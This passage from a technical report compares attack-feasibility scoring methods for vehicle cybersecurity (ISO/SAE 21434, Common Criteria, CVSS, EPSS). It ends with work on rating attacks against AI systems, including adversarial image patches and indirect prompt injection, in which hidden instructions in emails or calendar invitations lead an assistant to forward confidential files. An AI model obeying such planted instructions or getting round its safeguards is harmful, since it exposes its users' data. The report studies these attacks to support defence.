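The cellular path uses a network, so its feasibility is again high. All three methods agree on this rating, but they would disagree about an attack through the diagnostic connector. Suppose someone plugs in a small device that sends the false lamp requests, and that preparing it takes a proficient attacker (3 points) a week (1) with restricted information (3) and standard equipment (0). The rest of the score depends on the attacker's access to the car, which Breier and Hou treat as moderate (4) for a workshop and difficult (10) for an unauthorised stranger. The attack therefore scores 11 for a mechanic and 17 for a stranger.

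| Path to the headlamp | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular network | 13, high | 3.89, high | High |
| Diagnostic connector, mechanic | 11, high | 0.91, very low | Very low |
| Diagnostic connector, stranger | 17, medium | 0.91, very low | Very low |

The results differ because CVSS multiplies its factors, while attack potential adds them. In CVSS, the 0.20 for physical access keeps the product low however easy the rest of the attack is. In attack potential, easy steps elsewhere can offset poor access. Breier and Hou object that the CVSS and attack-vector methods therefore rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, no matter how good the protection is.

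### Where the car scale departs from Common Criteria

Four of the five factors have the same points as in the general Common Criteria table, though the two most secret levels of knowledge have new names. The scale differs in how it groups totals and counts time.

ISO/SAE 21434 merges the two lowest bands of Common Criteria. Common Criteria separates a total of 9, at which a product fails every level, from a total of 10, at which it can still meet the lowest two. ISO/SAE 21434 rates both as high feasibility. It gives the same rating to a total of 0, which describes an attack that a layman could carry out in a day or less with a downloaded program. If someone published a tool that reduced the cellular attack from 13 points to 0, the rating would not change.

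ISO/SAE 21434 has five levels for elapsed time, while Common Criteria has ten. The ISO/SAE score jumps from 4 points for up to one month to 17 for up to six months, where Common Criteria has intermediate levels two or three points apart. An attack that takes more than a month therefore can't be rated as highly feasible under ISO/SAE 21434, even if a layman could do it with a laptop and unlimited access, because the time alone adds at least 17 points.

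The effect is largest near the top of the high band. If the cellular attack takes four weeks, the total remains 13 and its feasibility is high. If it takes five weeks, the total is

17 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 26,

which is very low. The extra week skips both of the ratings in between, because the jump of 13 points is wider than the medium and low bands put together. On the Common Criteria scale, five weeks would score 7 and the total would be 16, or Moderate. Few analysts can tell a four-week attack from a five-week one in advance, so the automotive rating depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can make to the accuracy it needs.

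The car method also gives each factor one value for the whole attack, whereas the smartcard scheme scores identification and exploitation separately. The rating therefore depends on what attackers already know at the time of the assessment.

### From feasibility to a risk value

A threat scenario usually has several attack paths, and the standard gives as an example the rule that it takes the highest feasibility among them. In the notation of Breier and Hou, with φ for the feasibility rating,

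φ(t) = max φ(P),

where t is the threat scenario and P runs over all the paths that lead to it. Common Criteria keeps the lowest total for the same reason: a hard path is no protection if an easier one leads to the same result. The forged lamp request has high feasibility because the cellular path does, regardless of how the connector is rated.

The analyst then looks up the risk value in a risk matrix, a grid with impact ratings along one side and feasibility ratings along the other. In the example matrix in Annex H, high feasibility gives a risk value of 4 for a major impact and 5 for a severe one. Very low feasibility gives 1 for a moderate or major impact and 2 for a severe one. The forged lamp request has major impact and high feasibility, so its risk value is 4. If the analyst had expected the cellular attack to take five weeks, and had found no easier path, the value would have been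 1.

Dantas and colleagues give the flooded bus a risk value of 2, based on a moderate safety impact and medium feasibility. They use only the safety rating, but the scenario's operational impact is major, so an analyst who took the highest rating across the four impact categories would use a different row of the matrix. Risk values from 1 to 5 are ranks, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2.

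### The treatment decision

For each threat scenario, the maker chooses to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example with an insurer or a supplier) or retain it. If the maker shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim and may have to monitor whether the assumption still holds. In the experience of Breier and Hou, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. Under that policy, the maker would reduce the risk from the forged lamp request.

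Because the easiest path sets the rating, a countermeasure can lower the risk value only if it makes that path harder. If the maker secures only the cellular connection, the mechanic's attack through the connector still scores 11 points, and the risk value stays at 4. Dantas and colleagues instead place a firewall between the gateway and the headlamp system, where it can filter malicious traffic from the cellular, Bluetooth and diagnostic connections. The analyst then rates the paths again to see whether the firewall has raised the effort enough.

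Breier and Hou add a way to decide which paths deserve attention before calculating a score. One path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. The dominated path cannot raise the risk while the other exists. Neither headlamp path dominates the other, because the cellular attack takes more time and skill but the connector attack requires more access. A secret key gives a clearer example. If an attacker can either read the key through an open debug port (an interface that engineers use during development) or recover it with difficulty from the chip's power consumption, the debug port path dominates. The maker should close the port first and then reassess the power attack.

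Some easier attack paths cannot be prevented, because the design of the car's network allows them. An attacker with access to the CAN bus can already block it by flooding it with messages, so that attacker gains nothing new from a sophisticated attack on the electronics that only makes a control unit restart.

Removing an asset is sometimes cheaper than protecting it. Breier and Hou describe a gateway whose software contains a diagnostic secret shared by every vehicle of the same type. In their example, the maker switches to certificates instead of testing whether the gateway resists two laboratory attacks. The car then stores only a public key, and an attacker gains nothing by reading it.

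### Assurance levels

How carefully engineers should build and test the countermeasure depends on a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), not on the risk value. Annex E of the standard introduces these levels, which run from CAL1 to CAL4, and the annex's example derives them from the impact and the attack vector. If the diagnostic connector were the only way to attack the headlamp, the major impact would give CAL1, the lowest level, but the cellular connection raises the level.

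CALs deliberately leave out most of what goes into attack feasibility. Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, explains that a CAL should rest on stable factors, whereas risk can change over time. A newly published attack can suddenly lower the effort needed, but the headlamp stays in the same position behind the gateway. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, gives this position as an example of another factor engineers may consider. A unit that communicates with other vehicles and has few barriers in front of it carries a higher static risk than an immobiliser behind a secure gateway.

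The maker assigns the CAL to a cybersecurity goal, such as protecting the integrity of lamp requests. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, uses the three levels of a newer draft to show how the CAL could affect the independent review of a component. CAL1 would require no independent review. At CAL2 the reviewer would need a different direct superior from the team that did the work, and at CAL3 the reviewer would have to be independent of that team's department in management, resources and release authority.

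The main difficulty is that "thorough" means different things along the supply chain. Mathematical proofs about a chip's design make sense for the chip's manufacturer but not for the company that assembles the car. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for each tier.

### Targeted attack feasibility

A high CAL supports confidence in the engineering, but it does not specify how strong a countermeasure has to be. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is meant to specify this by setting the feasibility rating an attack path should have once the countermeasures are in place. Krzeszewski says the drafters of ISO/SAE 21434 had the idea early but postponed it for lack of time. In their draft of a follow-up document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, TAF 1 stands for medium feasibility, TAF 2 for low and TAF 3 for very low.

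Lightman describes how a customer could use a target in a contract. The customer orders a component from a supplier for a system in which a secure gateway will protect it. The customer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, so the supplier must reduce the feasibility of the attack path to medium. The supplier can choose how to do this, and the customer does not have to disclose the design of the rest of the system.

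For the headlamp, the targets are not evenly spaced. The cellular attack scores 13 points and has high feasibility. One more point would meet TAF 1, and forcing the attacker to use specialised equipment would add four. TAF 3 requires at least 25 points, 12 more than the attack scores now. But a supplier who could show that the attack takes more than a month would add 13 points, enough to go from missing TAF 1 to meeting TAF 3.

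The target also means little unless both companies use the same rating method. Under the attack-vector approach, a company could change the rating of an attack that arrives over the network only by closing that route, not by strengthening encryption or improving the firewall.

PAS 8475 has repeatedly missed its expected publication dates. In December 2024 Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025. A year later Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in the first quarter of 2026. *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou describe the document as still under publication. The draft reduces the assurance levels from four to three (basic, intermediate and advanced) and places TAF in an informative annex, so companies could adopt the assurance levels without setting feasibility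 targets. As a Publicly Available Specification, it would be valid for three years and could be extended once for three more. Krzeszewski expected work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to begin in 2026, draw on both the assurance levels and TAF, and take more than three years.

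## What published attacks and repeated ratings show

A vehicle maker that relies on a feasibility rating when ordering a component assumes that another competent analyst would have rated the attack similarly, and that the attacks rated as easy are the ones attackers will try. There is little evidence on either point, and some of it comes from other scoring systems.

### One attack, four ratings

Breier and Hou applied the three rating methods in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 to attacks on a car's electronics. An attacker can work out a secret key by measuring how much power a chip draws while it encrypts. A brief dip in the supply voltage, or a pulse from an electromagnetic coil, can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a wrong password. Sometimes the attacker finds a debug port that the manufacturer left open. Equipment for disturbing the voltage starts at tens of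 dollars, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses starts at a few hundred.

Because these attacks require physical access, the CVSS and attack-vector methods rate the feasibility of them all as very low, even an attack through an open debug port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet. The attack-potential method can distinguish that attack from one on a key inside a laboratory-tested security chip, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what others have already published.

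| Attack on the electronics | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage dip during an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Power measurement of an unprotected cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
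| Electromagnetic pulse during a boot or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

In the last row, the first attacker is an expert (6 points) who needs up to six months (17) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. Once somebody has published the procedure, an expert who owns such a car can repeat it within a week (1 point instead of 17), so the total falls to 11. A workshop has the car for only hours or days, which adds 4 points. A stranger would have to remove the control unit and put it back unnoticed, which adds 10. If the impact is major, the risk value for the same pulse on the same chip ranges from 1 to 4 across these attackers.

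Each of the four totals can be right for the attacker it describes. Unlike the smartcard method, ISO/SAE 21434 does not score discovery and repetition separately, so analysts can easily get different answers by having different attackers in mind. The bands are also narrow compared with the effect of these assumptions. The high, medium and low bands are 14, 6 and 5 points wide, while publication lowers a score in the table by up to 16 points and the type of access changes it by up to 10.

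Breier and Hou would settle both assumptions in advance. The analyst rates the attack for someone who repeats a known procedure, unless evidence shows that the preparatory work must be redone for every unit. Cars stay in service for well over a decade, which gives procedures time to spread. The analyst also assumes the widest access that anyone capable of causing the damage could have. If every unit holds the same secret, an attacker can buy a spare unit on the parts market and work on it without a time limit.

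Breier and Hou chose the levels in the table themselves, drawing on published attacks, and they accept that other analysts might choose differently. They did not measure how well analysts agree, leaving a study with independent teams to future work.

### No credit for untested protection

How long an attack takes also depends on how well the chip resists it, which an analyst cannot tell from a diagram of the car's network. An analyst who rates the attack's feasibility as very low is therefore claiming that the chip is strong, whether or not anyone has checked. Under Breier and Hou's rule, the analyst uses the low attack potential scores of an attacker following a published recipe until there is evidence that the chip resists the attack.

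Their example is a gateway that stores the keys for authenticating messages inside the car. Without evidence of resistance, an attack that measures the power consumption of the gateway's chip scores 8 points, so its feasibility is high and, with a severe impact, its risk value is 5. If the supplier provides a summary of a laboratory evaluation that covers this chip in this configuration, the analyst can credit the chip with up to six months of resistance against an expert. The score for the same attack on the same chip then rises to 27, and the risk value falls to 2.

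The evidence an analyst needs depends on the attack's consequences. A written argument is enough for an attack with minor consequences. A severe attack confined to one car needs an evaluation summary. If a major or severe attack would also expose other cars, or would defeat a check that other protections depend on, the analyst needs test results that the assessment team can review. The analyst also needs test results instead of a summary if someone has already published an attack on the same family of chips.

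Evaluators give no credit for a description of countermeasures alone, because countermeasures can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Breier and Hou cite a parity check meant to detect altered bits, which failed against a laser because the laser usually flips several neighbouring bits at once. Another design shuffled its operations to hide the key, but the shuffling itself leaked information.

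The rule should make ratings more consistent because analysts start from the same default, but it doesn't make the default accurate. A strong chip that nobody has tested will look weak. The attack-vector method can be worse, though. It gives all seven physical attack paths in the example system a risk value of 1 or 2, so a maker that acts only on values of 3 or more would ignore even the open debug port. Under Breier and Hou's rules, five of the seven get a value of 4 or 5.

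### How companies apply the scales

Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, drew on their first months of using the standard at a direct supplier to vehicle makers. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues reported that the attack-potential method gave inconsistent results that often did not reflect reality, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. One analyst may take "window of opportunity" to mean how long the attacker needs with the car, while another may take it to mean how often the attacker gets near it.

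Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, tried to replace expert opinion on the window of opportunity with simulation. They modelled a Bluetooth attack with one attacker and one target car on different motorways in the United Kingdom, and combined the results with prior information to estimate the probability that the attack succeeds. Simulated traffic is a better basis for that estimate than a guess, but their approach also changes what the factor means. In the standard, the window of opportunity describes the access that an attack needs, whereas Kamtam and colleagues treat it as an indication of how likely an attack is. An analyst who added their probability to the points for expertise and equipment would be combining a likelihood with ratings of what the attack requires.

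Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 for the consultancy exida, commonly see organisations use HEAVENS instead of the standard's example method. HEAVENS is an older method that gives each factor from 0 to 3 points and leaves out elapsed time. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025), they compared the two methods' ratings for all 256 combinations of the four remaining factors. They report the same rating in 189 cases and a difference of one level in the other 67.

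This is weaker evidence than it looks. Röttgermann and colleagues fed identical inputs into both formulas, and no analyst rated an attack. The attack-potential method also needs a value for time, which they set at half the sum of the other four scores, so the comparison could not include a quick attack that requires great skill. Their formulas, as printed, also do not support the claim that the methods never differ by more than one level. For example, an expert (6) with confidential information (7), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0) scores 17, plus 8.5 for time. The total of 25.5 means very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same combination 6 points, which they translate as medium, two levels higher.

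Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to choose different levels and note that a numerical scheme cannot remove that uncertainty. Companies can also choose their own scales. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci rate attacks on an electric window, giving each factor 1 to 4 points. One attack totals 13 points and gets a low feasibility rating, but the example bands in the standard would rate 13 points as high feasibility. They also cite a comparison by Powley and colleagues, who found that the three Annex G methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

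IOActive's *Advancing Cybersecurity Programs* (2025) reports that the maturity of risk assessment also differs substantially between vehicle makers, "even the big ones", and that the people who write the assessments rarely deal with the regulatory authorities. A customer therefore needs to know the method, the scale and the assumed attacker to interpret a rating of "low".

### Two organisations scoring the same flaws

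CVSS gives more direct evidence about agreement between raters, because two organisations often score the same software flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its own analysts' scores with those of ICS-CERT, a government team that handles flaws in industrial control systems. Each comparison covers 320 values, eight for each of 40 flaws. Annex G borrows four of the eight for its feasibility rating: attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction.

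In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 03/31/2022* (2022), NVD and ICS-CERT chose the same value 257 times, or 80.3 per cent of the time. They agreed 92.2 per cent of the time in the January 2023 edition and 85.3 per cent in the February 2023 edition. NVD reserves its top category for contributors whose values match its analysts' at least 95 per cent of the time.

A rating combines several values, so small disagreements add up. If mismatches occurred at random, 80.3 per cent agreement on each value would mean that all four feasibility values matched for only 42 per cent of flaws (0.803⁴). With 92.2 per cent agreement, all four would match for 72 per cent. In practice, mismatches probably cluster in the flaws with the vaguest descriptions, which would leave more of the other flaws fully matched. Some mismatches are also too small to change the final rating.

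Other disagreements change the rating a good deal. For one flaw from 2020, ICS-CERT chose a local attack vector. NVD chose a network vector because its analyst lacked the information to rule one out. They also disagreed about whether the attacker needed privileges beforehand. With ICS-CERT's choices, the flaw's feasibility would be low under the attack-vector method, and its CVSS exploitability value would be about 2.0. With NVD's choices, the feasibility would be high and the exploitability value about 3.9.

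These percentages do not carry over directly to attack potential. CVSS has few options for each value, and some options are much more common than others, so two analysts will often agree by chance. Rating attack potential also requires harder judgements, such as how many weeks an expert would need. Both differences suggest that analysts would agree less often on attack potential, but only a study of attack potential could establish that.

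### Ratings from a language model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, used a language model to rate attacks. Their system, DefenseWeaver, divides the work among several instances of GPT-4. One proposes attacks on each component, another joins them into an attack tree, and a third picks a level for each of the five factors and explains its choice. To guide this choice, the system retrieves similar attacks from a library with about 5,000 expert ratings.

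The system then combines the steps as Dantas and colleagues did for the headlamp, and rates each scenario by its easiest path. The carmaker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES use the system, which has produced more than 8,200 attack trees.

Giving the model details of each component can make the ratings more specific. In two of the cars that Yang and colleagues examined, an attacker would take the same route from the infotainment unit through a gateway to the door control unit. The system rated the attack medium in the car whose gateway ran an outdated encryption library, and high in the car whose gateway had a newer library but an exposed maintenance port.

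Yang and colleagues tested attacks on four cars with the manufacturers' cooperation and report 11 confirmed attack paths. In two of these, the testers connected to a debug port but could not read the firmware because the chip blocked access, so only nine led to a working attack. The tests covered only scenarios that the system had rated medium or higher, so they could show that an attack was harder than its rating suggested but could not reveal easy attacks that the system had wrongly rated below medium.

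Seven security professionals also compared the system's attack trees with trees that experts had drawn by hand. On a scale from 1 to 4, the system's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty and the experts' trees 1.33. For how well the trees matched the actual components, the scores were 3.71 and 2.58. The system took less than half a minute per tree, and an expert took 36 minutes. But the reviewers did not judge the feasibility scores. A model that looks up earlier ratings may be more consistent than a group of analysts, but it would also repeat any mistakes those ratings share.

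### What adding up the levels loses

Part of the instability comes from the arithmetic. The levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no measured distance between them. An expert has more skill than a proficient attacker, but nobody has shown that this gap equals the one between a proficient attacker and a layman, or that it is worth slightly less than a month of work. Authors set these distances when they assign points to the levels, and different authors set them differently.

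Three publications each give a different score for an attack that takes up to six months. The table applies each score to the first attacker with the electromagnetic pulse, using the standard's bands and keeping the other factors unchanged.

| Time scale printed in | Points for up to six months | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and Hou | 17 | 27 | Very low |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs | 10 | 20 | Low |
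| Röttgermann and colleagues | 4 | 14 | Medium |

All three scales put the lengths of time in the same order, but the resulting ratings fall in three different bands. The choice of points can even reverse which of two attacks is rated easier. Suppose one attack takes a proficient attacker five weeks with ordinary tools, and another takes an expert five days with bespoke equipment. If five weeks count for 17 points, the slow attack scores 20 and the fast one 14, so the fast one is rated easier. If five weeks count for 10 points, the slow attack scores 13 and is rated easier instead.

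A total score also doesn't show what makes an attack hard. The cellular attack on the headlamp scored 13 because it needs an expert, two weeks and restricted information. Reading a car's memory through an open debug port also scores 13 when the attacker is a stranger, but nearly all of that is for getting access to the car. A better car alarm would hinder only the second attack. According to Breier and Hou's summary, Schröder and Breier used several separate indicators in their work on machine-learning models for automated driving, and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

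The factors also change together. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack that works without knowledge of the system. Removing that requirement lowers the score by 13 points, to 8, and raises the feasibility rating from low to high. Knowledge of the target is worth at most 11 points in the standard's example, so the score for at least one other factor must have fallen too.

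The same paper also shows that the scale can fail to distinguish between attacks at the top. The standard's risk matrix gives the maximum value of 5 to both the stealthy attack and crude attacks such as flooding the network, because all of them combine high feasibility with a severe impact. The rating doesn't reflect whether the car could detect the attack, so the paper adds a factor for evasion.

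Breier and Hou's dominance test compares two paths one factor at a time, so it doesn't require points. On any scale where a higher level never counts as easier, the dominating path is rated at least as feasible as the other, so the result holds for all three time scales above.

However, dominance cannot rank many pairs of attack paths. It cannot rank the five-week attack against the five-day attack, because the first takes longer but the second takes more skill and better equipment. It also compares paths only with each other, so it does not show whether the easiest one is easy enough to worry about.

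### The attacks that researchers publish

Even consistent ratings would be of limited use if attackers ignored the attacks rated as easy. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on car electronics from 2008 to 2025, covering keyless entry, immobilisers, control units and vehicle computers. All ten involved physical access to a component, so the CVSS and attack-vector methods would have rated their feasibility as very low.

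In seven of the ten studies, researchers got in through a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the device. Two of those seven used an interface that was already accessible, and five disturbed the chip as it checked whether to allow access. Only four of the ten studies included an attack on the encryption itself. One team needed about three days and 300,000 attempts to extract the complete firmware of an instrument cluster by disturbing its voltage. Another used standard programming tools to read master keys from a control unit, and could then clone a car's remote control from a single intercepted signal.

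This pattern fits the idea that attackers look for a way around strong encryption. It also shows why the effort needed to attack one car can be misleading, since the first success may take weeks but the next car may take only minutes. In eight of the ten studies, the attack gave the researchers a secret or firmware shared by many units, or defeated a check that other protections relied on.

The review cannot show how often such attacks happen. Breier and Hou picked the studies deliberately, and all of them report a success, so a team that spent six months on a well-protected chip and failed would not appear. Researchers also choose their targets to get a result that nobody has published before, whereas a thief can keep using an old method that still opens cars.

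### Attacks that owners pay for

In some common attacks on cars, the owner pays a workshop to reprogram the engine controller for more power or to switch off emission controls. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attack-vector method gives these attacks a low feasibility rating because they require physical access, although industry reports describe them as frequent. The owner has unlimited time with the car and no reason to stop the attack.

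The attack-vector method is mainly at fault here. An owner gets 0 points for access under attack potential. Breier and Hou scored an owner's attack on a speed limiter at 11 points, which means high feasibility, whereas the attack-vector method rates it very low. In this case the attack-potential rating matches actual behaviour, provided the analyst counts the owner as an attacker.

Oberti and colleagues propose adjusting the ratings to reflect what people are doing. Their software searches Twitter for terms such as "chiptuning" and uses the number and popularity of the posts to change the weights for attacks that owners approve of. When they limited the search to recent posts, the preferred route shifted from opening up the controller to using the diagnostic connector in the cabin. Posts are a rough guide because people advertise tuning but not theft, so Oberti and colleagues do not change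 the weights for attacks by outsiders.

They also estimate whether an attack pays. If developing a modification has a fixed cost F, an owner will pay a price p for it, each installation costs c, and n sellers share the market, the break-even number of sales is

F × n / (p − c).

In an invented example, a seller who spends €50,000 on development, charges €500 per car and has costs of €100 per car breaks even after 125 sales. Five such sellers would need 625 sales between them. The effort an attack takes affects the seller's costs, but the price depends on how much owners want the modification. Two modifications that take equal effort could therefore sell in very different numbers.

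### Predicting exploitation from data

Analysts can compare the effort needed to exploit a published software flaw with what attackers later do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It is trained on records of past exploitation and uses information such as the type of flaw, the affected product and whether working attack code is public.

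Attack potential, CVSS and EPSS measure different things, though people often use all three to decide what to fix.

| | Attack potential | CVSS | EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Effort a particular attack takes | Severity of a flaw, including how it can be reached | Probability that someone exploits a flaw soon |
| Basis | Judgement and laboratory tests | Fixed questions about the flaw | Records of exploitation |
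| Works before anyone has published the flaw | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes attackers' interest into account | No | No | Indirectly |

Attack potential and EPSS sometimes change together. If someone releases a working attack program, attack potential falls and EPSS usually rises. But an easy attack can still have a low EPSS score if attackers have little interest in the target. Suppose the same simple attack works on a popular office router and on a discontinued label printer. Both take the same effort to attack, but many more criminals will look for the router. EPSS can reflect that difference because its data include attackers' past choices.

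EPSS cannot replace an effort rating for a new car, because it scores only published flaws and vehicle makers carry out a TARA while they are still designing the system. Kamtam and colleagues note that records of past security incidents involving connected vehicles are not readily available, so vehicle makers also lack the data to build an equivalent.

*An (Updated) Journey Through Attack Potential, CVSS Score And EPSS Score*, a conference talk by Santucci from Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes that Common Criteria evaluators use CVSS to help rate attack potential and EPSS to help decide whether to accept the flaws that remain. The abstract mentions a pilot project but gives no results.

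A direct test would be to score several thousand flaws by attack potential on the day they are published, then check a year later what share of the flaws in each rating band attackers had exploited. If that share was no higher for flaws rated easy to exploit than for those rated hard, the ratings would be a poor guide to what attackers do, even if they measured effort perfectly.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

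The overall share of exploited flaws limits what such a test could find. Clubic, a French technology news site, published figures from the security firm VulnCheck in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

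Since only 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws are exploited, most easy attacks must go unused. If a fifth of recorded flaws took very little effort to exploit, and every exploited flaw were among them, attackers would still have used only 1.4 out of every 20 easy flaws, or 7 per cent. Low effort may make exploitation more likely, but it is far from enough to predict it.

Although the share of flaws that were exploited held steady, the number exploited roughly doubled along with the number recorded. At 1.4 per cent, the 2025 total of under 50,000 flaws corresponds to fewer than 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 flaws correspond to about 1,400.

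The number of attacks may have changed by a quite different amount, because VulnCheck's share counts a flaw once whether a criminal used it against one company or ten thousand. The share is consistent with a fixed number of attackers spreading the same number of break-ins over twice as many flaws. It is also consistent with those attackers automating their work and attacking many more victims through each flaw.

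The steady share also does not show that exploiting a flaw takes as much effort as before. AI tools could lower the share by helping researchers report many minor flaws that no attacker wants, but also raise it by making the useful flaws easier to exploit, and the two effects could cancel out. The 2026 figure may still increase, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months after its publication and defenders do not notice every attack. To estimate the number of attacks from the number of exploited flaws, an analyst would need to know how many attackers are active, how often they try and how often they succeed. Expert risk models try to estimate these quantities.

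## Effort ratings already applied to attacks on AI systems

Standards drafters, academic researchers and AI companies have begun to rate attacks that involve AI models, but they do not all rate the same thing. If someone emails a hidden instruction to an office worker, and the worker's AI assistant reads it and forwards confidential files, that is an attack on an AI system. If a user talks a chatbot into answering a request that its developer wants it to refuse, the user has got past the model's safeguards but has not yet harmed anybody. If the user then follows the answer to break into a company's network, the network is the target and the model is only a tool.

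In Common Criteria's terms, each case has a different target of evaluation (TOE): the assistant, the safeguards or the company's network. A score for one is a poor guide to the others, since someone might get past the safeguards in an afternoon and then need three months to get into the network. The scales below rate attacks on AI systems and the effort of getting past safeguards.

### A points table for image recognition

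ISO/IEC 25959 is a planned standard that would adapt the attack potential table to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, mainly covers image recognition, including its use in face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. An attacker can fool such a system with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misreads it. For example, a patch on a stop sign can make a car's software mistake the sign for a speed limit sign.

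The proposers are concerned first with how much an evaluator would have to read. A Common Criteria laboratory has to search public sources for attacks that might work on the product. About 2,750 papers published between 2022 and 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 had "poisoning attacks", which corrupt the data a model learns from. Counting titles probably exaggerates the contrast, because people report most software flaws in databases rather than papers. Even so, a laboratory with a few months for a low-assurance evaluation cannot work through 2,750 papers.

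It could skip the papers whose attacks take more effort than the product has to withstand. The proposers found the general table in ISO/IEC 18045 unusable for this without changes or extra guidance, because it has to cover every type of IT product and contains nothing specific to deep learning. The table's four levels of attack potential also do not match the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high).

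The proposers would keep the five factors but express them in terms that deep learning researchers already use. One is whether an attack is white-box (the attacker knows the model's internals) or black-box (the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results). They also list GPU time (time on the processors that train and run neural networks), the minimum number of queries to the model, and how hard the alteration is to notice.

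Most of these fit naturally among the five factors. GPU time combines equipment with elapsed time, and the number of queries resembles the number of smartcards an attacker must obtain. The visibility of the alteration is harder to place because it describes the finished attack rather than what the attacker needed to carry it out.

*SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, applies the attack-potential method of ISO/SAE 21434. It bases the score for knowledge of the target on how much access the attacker has to the model's internals (white-box, grey-box or black-box). This is convenient but can mislead, because Common Criteria scores knowledge by how closely the developer guards it. If a manufacturer builds a product on a model that anyone can download, a white-box attack may need only public information, and it would then score 0 for knowledge.

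*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, relies less on judgement. It calculates the attacker's effort from the attack time in seconds, the computing resources and the number of steps. Two laboratories could reproduce those figures more easily than agree on who counts as an expert. But the attack time excludes the months someone may have spent inventing the attack, whereas Common Criteria includes them in elapsed time.

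The proposal describes how a laboratory would use the new table at three levels of risk. For an app that sorts personal photographs, the laboratory would consider only black-box attacks by someone who knows little about deep learning. For an automated checkout, it would focus on attacks that researchers have carried out with physical objects, such as a patch that makes an expensive drink register as a cheap one. For autonomous driving, it would assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and the details of its defences. It would also try to adapt promising attacks that so far work only on digital images to real lighting and camera angles.

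Publication can make an attack much easier to repeat, as with the electromagnetic pulse on a car's chip. A laboratory that filters papers by the effort the original attack took could therefore discard an attack that has since become easy.

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications (2020)* points out that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer an easier attack that reaches the same goal without targeting the AI system. For example, a thief at the automated checkout could put the drink in a coat pocket. But the easiest attack can change. If the shop starts searching coats, the patch may become worth the effort.

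The project is at an early stage. In its catalogue entry *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) dates the start of the preparatory stage to 18 September 2025. By 25 February 2026, it listed a working draft at stage 20.60, the end of that stage. The committee, enquiry and approval stages still come before publication.

Eight national bodies had supported the project, and eight editors from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States were leading it, according to the project editor's abstract for a talk on 1 October 2026 (ICCC, *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*, 2026). The editors were still developing the attack scenarios. The talk was also to cover large language models and AI agents, which go well beyond the image recognition in the formal scope. Testing the ratings on a model product was only a possible future project, so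 there is no evidence yet that two laboratories would reach the same score.

### The car standard applied to AI assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the TARA of ISO/SAE 21434 to assistants built on Google's Gemini models. They rated attacks that hide instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document that the assistant later reads. They wanted to challenge a common belief that attacking an AI product takes expertise in machine learning, costly processors and inside knowledge of the model.

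The method has six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. The scale runs in the opposite direction to attack potential, so a higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or smartphone | GPU, server or software-defined radio | Cluster of GPUs | Tools that only threat actors own |
| Expertise | Layman | Computing graduate | Someone with doctoral-level AI skills | Group of data scientists |
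| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often, such as at certain hours | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | None, or public | User's email address | User's password | How the assistant works internally |
| Elapsed time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
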